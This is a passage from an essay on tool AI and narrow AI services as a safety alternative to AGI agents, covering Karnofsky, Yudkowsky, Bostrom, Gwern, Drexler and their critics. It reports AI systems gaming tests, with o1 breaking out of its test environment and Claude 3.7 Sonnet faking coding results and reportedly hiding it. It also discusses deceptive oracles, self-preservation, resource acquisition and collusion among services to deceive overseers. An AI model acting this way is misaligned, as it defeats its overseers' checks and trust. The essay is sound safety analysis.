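# Tool AI and narrow AI as a safety strategy instead of building AGI

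## What tool AI means and why it was proposed

Tool AI is artificial intelligence designed to remain an instrument under human control. Several researchers propose it as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They think society could get most of what it wants from AI, such as new medicines and faster science, without building machines that match or exceed people at almost everything and also act on their own. They disagree about what makes a system a tool. The definition may depend on what the system can do with its conclusions, how wide a range of work it covers, or whether there is proof that people can control it.

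### Breadth and independence

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as sorting spam from email. General-purpose AI handles many unrelated tasks with one system, as when the same chatbot drafts a letter, explains a tax form and repairs a spreadsheet formula. An agent is an AI system that carries out actions towards a goal, with varying degrees of human supervision. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round the furniture until it has covered the floor is a simple agent. AGI here means AI that performs nearly all human cognitive tasks at or above expert level and can act on its own. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and design its products for months without anybody directing it.

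How many things an AI can do and how independently it acts are separate properties. A self-driving car is narrow because it only drives, but it is autonomous because nobody approves each turn. A chatbot that only answers questions can discuss almost anything, so it is general, but it is passive because its text changes nothing until a reader acts on it.

Katja Grace, who wrote the guide to an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished whether an AI pursues goals from whether humans oversee it in her post *Superintelligence 15*. Her example was an AI that continually reads scientific papers and produces readable science books, without optimising for any particular result. Such a program would run unattended but have little goal-directedness.

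### Karnofsky's tool mode

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AGI. Its staff expected an AGI to maximise a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each possible outcome. They therefore thought safety depended on finding a "Friendly" function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

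Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute, and he thought a Friendly function would not save anyone. He put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched the machine on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and he preferred a different kind of machine.

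His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask again, or drive another way.

He then generalised the example into a pair of two-step programs. Both first use their data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, such as minutes saved. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions, while an agent executes it. Only the second step differs, so programmers can build either program wherever they can separate the scoring from what follows. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with their scores.

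This structure is also why he expected no deception. An agent might mislead people because misleading them raises P. A tool only calculates what would raise P and displays the result; neither step instructs it to raise P in the world. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. A tool could still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect intentional deception. He also distinguished his tool, which had no wants that needed containing, from oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, because writers at the time pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box or an agent carefully built to want to be helpful.

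Karnofsky went further and argued that tool mode "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He wrote that practically all existing software could run that way and usually did, while it kept overtaking people in new domains. He also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. A general system in tool mode could also aid safety research by helping people think through the design of a safe agent and test a proposed utility function before giving it to anything that acts.

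Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. If better scoring requires more data, the tool treats its current data as fixed and recommends collecting more. If engineers want a system that improves itself, they can stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. He also considered the worry that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, which the writer Gwern Branwen later developed into a full economic argument. Karnofsky thought this worry justified security measures against reckless builders but did not support Friendliness theory.

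### Whether withholding action is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a very powerful optimiser without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Karnofsky found that essay vague and complained that it did not address the analogy to ordinary software. Yudkowsky took up the analogy in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He allowed that a "planning Oracle", his term for Karnofsky's tool, might turn out to be the best design, but he disagreed that it is simple.

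Karnofsky had described the tool as a few lines of code that loop through all possible actions, predict and score the outcome of each, and report the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not check all possible routes, and that no computer could check all possible plans for a hard problem. Real planners use shortcuts, so the answer depends on the search method as well as on the goal. He used Rubik's Cube to show how hard it can be to find a good search method. Mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, then another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. A machine that planned better than humanity on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, unlike a route finder, whose workings an engineer can follow.

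The display step has its own difficulties. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a user asks a planner why a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, they may have to take the answer on faith. Requiring explanations to be understandable can lead to other failures. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and close. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true. A machine scored on the accuracy of its reports could therefore produce self-fulfilling prophecies, one scored on how well things turn out could produce useful falsehoods, and one scored on the user's happiness would be under pressure to get the user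 onto drugs.

Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software runs as a tool by default. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without human approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that requires their approval and overlook the rest. These examples are consistent with Karnofsky's claim that most software *can* run as a tool, but his claim that it usually *does* looks doubtful. Whether it does depends on how much time and effort a human check takes and how much it improves the result.

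The protein is the weaker of the two examples of taking an answer on faith, because a laboratory could make the molecule and test it without understanding the prediction. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a safeguard for oracles based on the same principle as the protein test, which is that people can check an answer without trusting the system that gave it. If an oracle supplies a mathematical proof, for example, a mechanical procedure can check each step. When checking takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample of answers. But Bostrom noted that a deceptive system may answer truthfully only when it predicts that someone could verify the answer. Questions whose answers nobody can verify therefore remain unsafe to ask,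 and they include many of the questions people would want a superintelligence to answer.

He also objected that an oracle built to maximise its accuracy over all future questions would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easy ones. Bostrom suggested loading a single question, letting the program run for a fixed number of steps, and resetting the machine before the next question. These precautions would not prevent misuse by whoever controls the oracle, who would gain enormous power. Grace's summary of the chapter also notes that the different kinds of system can more or less emulate one another. For example, an oracle asked how best to get something done can print step-by-step instructions, or even the source code of a machine that would carry them out. Bostrom still thought an oracle would be easier to confine than a system that acts, and he considered this a reason to build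 one first.

Bostrom argued that ordinary software is safe mainly because it is weak, which makes it a poor model for a safe superintelligence. Even weak search methods find solutions that nobody intended. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that engineers thought indispensable. It produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby personal computers. If a far stronger search produced a plan for the economy that was equally unforeseen, the plan would do harm whether a machine or a person carried it out. Bostrom also worried that, before displaying any result, a program sophisticated enough to plan its own calculations might acquire more computers or remove whatever could interrupt it.

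Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI's advice could itself lead people to turn the tool into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI, which may be the most effective thing its controller owns. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The plan need not say this openly. It could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the system constantly and always do what it recommends.

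A commenter objected that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would stop. Armstrong answered that stopping after producing a plan does not change what is in the plan. He conceded that he could show the effect only in a toy setup, and that the real question was how far it generalises. Google Maps cannot recommend its own promotion, because the only actions it scores are routes along roads. A planner that scores any action, including changes to itself, lacks that protection. So part of the safety in Karnofsky's example comes from narrowness, which his general-purpose tool would lack.

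### Accuracy without persuasion

A defender of tool mode can meet several of these objections by asking what the program scores. It might score plans by what would happen if people carried them out, or messages by what would happen once people read them. Deception can raise the score only if the program scores messages. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted this part of the essay for discussion, pointed out this choice in Karnofsky's prediction step, where the program could condition on humans implementing the action or on its own computation producing that output. If it conditions on implementation, it shows a monstrous plan undisguised, because soothing language would not raise the plan's score. The prophecy of death also loses its advantage, because it works only by being read. A later design, the counterfactual oracle, extends the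 idea by choosing its answer as if nobody would ever read it.

This is a good reply to the charge that every powerful tool must be a manipulator. It is a weaker reply to Armstrong, because "make the AI an agent" can still earn the top score, though the user would have a better chance of noticing it. It also assumes that the user can recognise a bad plan. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases and make people immortal. Anyone could choose between those, but a long, technical plan is harder to judge. Grace observed that any preview of such a plan must compress a large and complicated future into a short conversation, so the system has to predict which details would trouble the listener. If it predicts wrongly and has no sign of the error, the preview will leave out the details that matter.

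The reply also doesn't show how to build such a system. Karnofsky's argument depends on a scoring step that programmers can identify and separate from the rest. Developers of modern chatbots don't write one; they train a neural network. When they train it on people's ratings of its answers, even an entirely passive system can learn to give answers that people like, whether or not they are accurate. Karnofsky accepted that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, such as "black box" emulation of a human mind, but he thought most of these would defeat Friendliness theory too. If the scoring step can be separated, anyone with access to the code can replace "display" with "execute".

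Later authors propose different limits. The engineer Eric Drexler proposes that many AI services, each with a bounded task, do the work of one general agent. The physicist Max Tegmark asks developers to demonstrate that people can control a system. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants no system to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination he calls the triple intersection. In *Keep The Future Human*, he counts even general and powerful systems as tools if meaningful human control over them is guaranteed.

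| Author | Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | No execution | The system displays its best-scoring action and a person decides what to do |
| Drexler | Bounded tasks | Each AI service works on a set task with limited time and resources |
| Tegmark | Demonstrated controllability | Developers show that people can keep the system under control |
| Aguirre | No triple intersection | No single system is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once |

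## The argument that agents will outcompete tools

Karnofsky foresaw that some people would build agents to get ahead of rivals, and thought this called for security measures. Gwern Branwen, who writes about statistics and AI on his own website, sees a much more fundamental problem. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents are worth more than tools because they spare people the work of approving and carrying out advice. He also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to compute, what to learn from and what to try. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressure on the people who build and buy these systems.

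The two claims need different evidence. If millions of people buy agents, that supports the economic claim, but they might buy them for convenience, even if a tool would have reached equally good conclusions.

### Human review as the bottleneck

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s gets, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

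Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine to draft a document and one to review it. An AI that drafts 100 times faster cuts the nine hours to about five minutes, so the whole job takes about 65 minutes and is 9.2 times faster. If the firm drops the review, the job takes about five minutes and is 111 times faster. Further progress in AI hardly helps a firm that keeps the review. If drafting becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole job is 9.9 times faster with review and 1,111 times faster without it.

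Firms therefore become more tempted to drop the review as the AI improves. Dropping it would have saved one hour out of ten before the AI arrived, but now it saves 60 minutes out of 65. Gwern expects firms to eventually replace the reviewer with an AI, even one that is worse in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the program can never make decisions more than twice as fast, which Gwern calls a crippling disadvantage. Trading suits the argument especially well because each decision is urgent. A firm that writes documents can hire more reviewers and work on many jobs at once, so review mainly adds to its wage bill, but hiring more reviewers would not shorten the delay on each trade.

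Reviewers may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players no longer had to be grandmasters. They chose among moves the program suggested, and their choices still helped win games. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Gwern expects the same in other fields, where people who rely on a machine will lose the skill to check it and eventually introduce more errors than they correct.

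He also thinks that people want results rather than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route, for example, wants to get to the destination without driving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly contrasts instructions such as "send this email" with goals such as "increase customer satisfaction", and argues that selection pressures favour systems that can pursue such goals.

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model example of a tool, is really a tool. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic on the roads, and Google collects the resulting data. The service as a whole therefore tries things in the world and adjusts to the results. The agent is arguably the company and its software together, since engineers decide which experiments to run. YouTube is a clearer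 case. It used to have a system that predicted which video a user would watch next. It replaced that system with one that used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it according to how well they score. The project's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

### Reasons to keep AI controllable

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is strong pressure in the other direction too.

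They concede much of the point about review. If a human must approve every action, they write, the person usually ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe one. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight and list many others. A firm can audit a system before using it and monitor it for unusual behaviour. It can give the system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and have it pass uncertain cases to a person. In the drafting example, a firm that reviewed one document in ten would spend an average of 11 minutes on each job and work about 53 times faster than before, though it would miss any errors in the other nine.

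Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. When a task such as controlling a nuclear reactor requires superhuman speed, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to want control for commercial reasons, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes, and fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that safety helped to cause commercial success here, partly because regulators could revoke a licence.

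Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample to their own argument. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators stopped them. Researchers still dispute what harm the feeds have done, whereas people know whom to blame when a car crashes. They also leave out military AI, which Gwern uses to support his argument. He says operational pressure leads the people who oversee American drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

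Waymo's cars drive themselves, so its success doesn't show that a tool can beat an agent. Its carefully controlled agent beat carelessly controlled ones, which is good evidence that markets can reward control, but not that they will reward Karnofsky's rule against execution. Waymo's approach fits better with Aguirre's wider definition, under which an autonomous system can count as a tool if people keep meaningful control over it.

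### The adoption of agents in 2025 and 2026

To measure what developers let agents do, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford examined 177,436 software functions that agents can call, for example to read a database, send an email or click on a web page (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). Developers call these functions "tools", a usage unrelated to the term "tool AI". Stein collected them from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting AI models to other software, and used a language model to classify them. Fourteen human experts checked samples and agreed with 81% of the model's decisions about whether a function reads, analyses or changes something.

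Between November 2024 and February 2026, functions that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among functions released by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose functions, which let an agent operate in an open-ended environment such as a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers included the ability to act. The figures for generality are less reliable, because human experts agreed with the classifier only 72% of the time.

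These numbers fit Gwern's economic forecast, but they are limited evidence for it. A download shows that somebody installed a function, but not whether an agent ever used it. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and software development accounted for 90% of server downloads. The study shows that developers who use agents increasingly let them act, but it cannot show whether agents are displacing systems that only give answers, because every function in the sample exists to serve an agent.

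Some of Stein's findings support Narayanan and Kapoor instead. Outside finance, few functions let agents act in high-stakes occupations, and medical ones process images but do not authorise prescriptions. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Finance is moving faster, with the number of servers that can make payments growing from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

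Stein also cites usage data for Comet, an agent made by Perplexity that can do tasks in a web browser, such as booking flights. People in knowledge-intensive occupations use it most.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reported that one sceptic, apparently Narayanan, would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Download and usage figures do not show whether any agent has passed that test or whether agents reason better than tools. Drexler doubts that AGI agents offer any compelling value over a collection of AI services, while Aguirre and Tegmark would respond to competitive pressure with legal limits.

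### How acting could make a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument starts from the many choices involved in learning and reasoning. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Gwern treats each choice about how such a network works as a kind of action, and he finds these actions at several levels:

- While a network works on a question, it can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, a technique called attention, and how long to keep computing.
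- During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from and how strongly to adjust the network after each one.
- Before training, a program can choose the network's design, such as the number of layers, which engineers would otherwise set by hand.
- In the world or a simulation of it, a system can try something and learn from the result.

A program that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose a line from 0 to 1 is red to the left of a hidden boundary and blue to the right, and a program has to locate the boundary to within 0.001. If it receives the colours of random points, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them before the nearest red and blue points are that close together. If it picks the points itself, it can ask for the colour of the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers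 shrink it to 1/1,024. Locating the boundary to within a millionth would take about a million random points or 20 chosen ones.

In active learning, a system chooses its own examples. On a toy problem with only one boundary and no wrong labels, this reduces the number of labels needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey of active learning. The savings on real problems are usually much smaller.

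There is good evidence that the choice of data matters in practice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. But researchers gathered and filtered those datasets, so the result doesn't show that an agent has to choose the data.

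A tool can use active learning too. Karnofsky's tool would recommend which data to collect next, and a person could look up the ten colours and type them in. This would be slower, because each question depends on the previous answer, which a person has to supply. In this case the argument about intelligence reduces to the argument about human review, that waiting for people slows the tool down.

Waiting becomes hopeless when a system has to make many attempts. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. A fixed record of random movements would contain almost no successful grips to learn from, whereas an agent can test its best attempt, improve it and test again. Similarly, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

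Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent always performs at least as well as the best tool. An agent can decline to take any action except communicating, which makes it a tool, and it can do better than a tool where other actions help. Gwern notes that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. The proof does not address the safety concern behind tool AI. It shows that a perfect agent would not act when acting was harmful, but people turn to tools because they cannot yet be sure that a real agent will refrain.

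Much of what Gwern counts as action would not have worried Karnofsky. A chatbot changes nothing outside the computer when it concentrates on certain words in a question. Even AlphaGo, once trained, could serve as a tool by displaying its best move for a person to play. Gwern's examples are good evidence that systems learn more when they can act during training. But his case that they must also act once people are using them depends much more on the economic argument.

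### Prediction and reinforcement learning

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents are specialised for different things. He argued that most of a language model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. He put pretraining's share of the computation behind systems like GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, at 99.9%. He compared the pretrained model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, to which developers add a light adapter to make a chatbot or an agent. Pretraining can use so much more computation because the data already exist, whereas a model could never get through trillions of training steps if it had to act and wait for a reward at each one. Barak didn't deny that people would build useful agents, and he didn't insist on a human in every loop.

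The predictive models that Barak compares to a forklift were still improving in late 2026. Researchers measure prediction by pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and the evaluation group METR analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggested the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

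But pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns afterwards. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876 against about 0.90, but scored 137, below o3, according to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* by the Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models,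 which work through a problem at length before they answer.

This is the best evidence for Gwern's claim about intelligence, and it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning adds only a light adapter. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning could replace prediction, since o3 also began with pretraining. It also doesn't show that a model has to act in the world to benefit from reinforcement learning. A user can ask a model like o3 a science question, read the answer and decide what to do, as Karnofsky proposed.

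Another reply is to let a system gather information while keeping its most intelligent part passive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design in which one component only makes predictions, while separate software runs searches and database lookups according to explicit rules that people can audit. The predictor can use records of earlier lookups to learn what they tend to return, without having any goal that the lookups serve. This answers the objection that a system without goals cannot investigate anything. Whether such a system could keep up with ordinary agents is unknown, because the paper leaves the design of a fully capable agent to later work.

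Reinforcement learning may also make a model less like a tool, even if the model only answers questions. The page *Aren't AIs just tools?* makes this argument on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Longer and harder tasks require more initiative, so training that makes a system more effective also tends to make it more driven. In one test, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and some users reported that it hid what it had done. Neither Anthropic's engineers nor the users had asked for this behavior.

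The Claude example shows that training can reward a shortcut nobody intended, as in Bostrom's case of the oscillator that turned out to be a radio. It is weaker evidence of drive, which would require a goal that persists from one task to the next. Shortcuts are still a problem for tool AI, because a coding model that only displays its work can give the user a program that cheats on its tests, and somebody has to read the code carefully to find out.

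## Drexler's proposal to replace a general agent with many AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares a single agent with a large collection of AI systems that could together do anything the agent could, whereas Karnofsky and Gwern both compare a single agent with a single tool. Each system is an AI service, limited in its task, time and resources. Some services are themselves agents, such as the software that steers a self-driving car. Drexler calls the collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), using "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in AGI.

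### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler starts from the way people develop AI. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires an ability to do everything. Advances in AI will let people gradually automate human tasks, including those in AI research, and each improvement in AI will speed up the next. By 2017, programs were already finding better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the options the programs searched.

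Once services can do the work of developers, they can produce new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to plan its operating schedule and no existing service can do it. One service would discuss the request with the staff, others would design, build and test the software, and others would monitor and upgrade it. The collection can therefore keep taking on new tasks indefinitely, although no system in it can do everything.

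The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually pictured one agent rewriting itself. Drexler also thinks progress could become extremely fast, but in his model AI technology as a whole improves, rather than a single agent. For example, a development service can build a translation program without changing itself, and the translation program has no components for developing AI.

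The proposal depends on separating learning from competence. People use "intelligent" to describe both a child's ability to learn and an expert's ability to do a job. In humans the two abilities go together, but developers can train an AI system, freeze it and release a fixed version. A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for example, pools the experience of its whole fleet, trains a new version centrally and tests it before release. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times faster than one. If each car rewrote its own software instead, nobody could be sure that it still matched the tested version.

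Drexler limits a system's purpose and resources more than its knowledge, so a system with a bounded task can still know a lot. Translation ends once the text is translated, but a translator gets better by knowing history, chemistry and psychology. In his 2019 *Book Review* of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a superintelligent Google Translate that could handle complicated multilingual puns but would still be just a translation app.

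Drexler forecasts that AI development, which was already producing services in 2019, can continue on the same path to superintelligent ability without a sudden breakthrough. He recommends that developers deliberately stay on this path, and he thinks they are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that fits what they already do. He still thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent "unless actively prevented", because many people want one and advanced services would make it easier to build.

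### An engineering design, task by task

Drexler works through engineering design because it looks like a job for a dangerous agent. The system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to the people who will carry them out. He splits the job into stages, which a town's plan for a footbridge can illustrate:

- A conversational service talks to the town's officials and turns their words and sketches into an informal description of the bridge.
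- Another service turns the description into a technical specification, and helps the officials refine it when, say, the width they want conflicts with their budget.
- Design services generate candidate bridges, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again. They store useful designs in a shared library.
- Other services screen the best candidates and compare them with competing designs before anybody builds one.
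- Experience with the finished bridge goes back to the services that develop design software.

People take part in the conversation that sets the objectives, and they oversee the results, but they don't approve every step. Drexler regards this oversight as part of the product, since a design service is poor if it doesn't find out what its clients want. Another service could predict what people would object to, so that the design software rejects a bridge that blocks the river before an official has to.

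The middle stage still contains the kind of search that Yudkowsky said an engineer could not follow. Drexler accepts that individual components may be opaque, and relies on controlling the information each one receives, the computation it can use and the channels it communicates through. No component has the task of improving itself or steering the future of the world. An AGI agent would have to do the same work inside one system, where people would find it much harder to inspect what passes between the stages.

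### Bounded goals and mutual checks

Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give a superintelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve more later. Drexler replies that these reasons don't apply to a task that soon ends. A translation service that spent computing time securing its own future would translate more slowly, and developers selecting for speed and quality would discard it. He expects well-optimised components to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a good argument against hidden long-term plans when developers can measure the quality of the work. It is weaker against bad work within the task, because a model can cheat without a long-term goal, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on coding tests.

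Drexler proposes to guard against bad work by having other systems check it. Several services propose answers, and others look for faults. Some writers object that superintelligent systems would collude to deceive the people consulting them. Drexler thinks collusion is easiest when there are few participants with similar histories and objectives, who meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can reverse all of these conditions by using many different systems, giving the critics opposing objectives, starting each problem without any memory of the last, and supplying only the information that each task requires. A single critic can then defeat the collusion by exposing the deception. Drexler hopes this arrangement will produce reliable answers even though no individual system is trusted.

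### Keeping up with agents

These precautions would achieve little if developers abandoned them for speed, as Gwern's argument about the human-review bottleneck predicts. Drexler answers by distinguishing doing research from guiding and monitoring it. A person who does one of the steps may delay the next, but someone who sets objectives, assesses results or watches for danger can do so while the research continues. Drexler adds that a better training algorithm need not affect the outside world until somebody builds an application with it. Basic research could therefore run at machine speed while people take their time over applications.

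That holds only if research systems stay inside the environments their developers put them in. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment before anyone had built an application with it.

Drexler concedes that competition will push people to let AI control missiles, vehicles and financial trades, where speed can decide the outcome. He expects much less pressure to hand over strategy, where quality matters more than speed. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy allows for a very fast counterstrike. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one on instinct. Drexler also expects senior people to want to keep their authority.

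Drexler's boldest claim is that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Services could do the work people want done, such as driving cars, proving theorems and caring for patients, and other services could coordinate them behind a single interface. Developers of an AGI agent would need to create the same abilities and also fit them into one self-modifying system. The claim is partly true by definition, because a comprehensive set of services would leave no task for an agent to add. But the services might still be slower, more expensive or worse than the agent.

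Drexler doesn't claim that AI services are inherently safe. Criminals could use them, and people could use them to build dangerous agents. Competition could favour advice that people like over advice that is true, as it often does with news. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he admits that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems. He thinks it is particularly hard to deal with the threat from people who deliberately build systems to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

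### Objections from Ngo, Shah and Alexander

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months and then objected to it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that complex work can be divided neatly among services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. The best reply is that people need not design the division themselves. Drexler describes a Google translation network whose internal "experts" became specialised during training. But Ngo's objection was to requiring modules that people can understand,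 because he expected learned ones to work better. He noted that, by a loose enough definition, each lobe of the human brain is a service, and the combination is still unsafe in all the usual ways. The reply therefore keeps the efficiency of dividing the work but gives up much of the oversight that the division was supposed to allow.

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* also raises the problem of who combines the services. An overseer that could assemble them for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to pursue plans over long periods, much like the agent Drexler wants to avoid. Ngo anticipated the reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, and thought the real disagreement was then about whether such an overseer could compete. In his example, a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice has no reason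 to keep the executive, and may end up with a system instructed to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought a human executive could stay without slowing the company much, because the AI would do most of the thinking and the person would only check that the AI's reasoning made sense. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the humans would be more like its board of directors.

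Shah based his own objection on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, networks that learned a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them gradually. Drexler doubted that this pattern would extend to a single system for all tasks. To train one system to converse, drive and do research, developers would have to find inputs and objectives that suited every task, and in 2017 networks still had trouble transferring skills between similar games. Shah allowed that an integrated system might specialise in a bounded task.

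Alexander thought that services would be less effective than agents, and that people would therefore come under pressure to build agents eventually. Drexler's best answer is that if powerful services come first, people can use them to prepare defences before anybody builds a dangerous agent. But it isn't clear why there would be time to prepare, since a customer could ask for an agent as soon as the services were good enough to build one.

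### What language models changed

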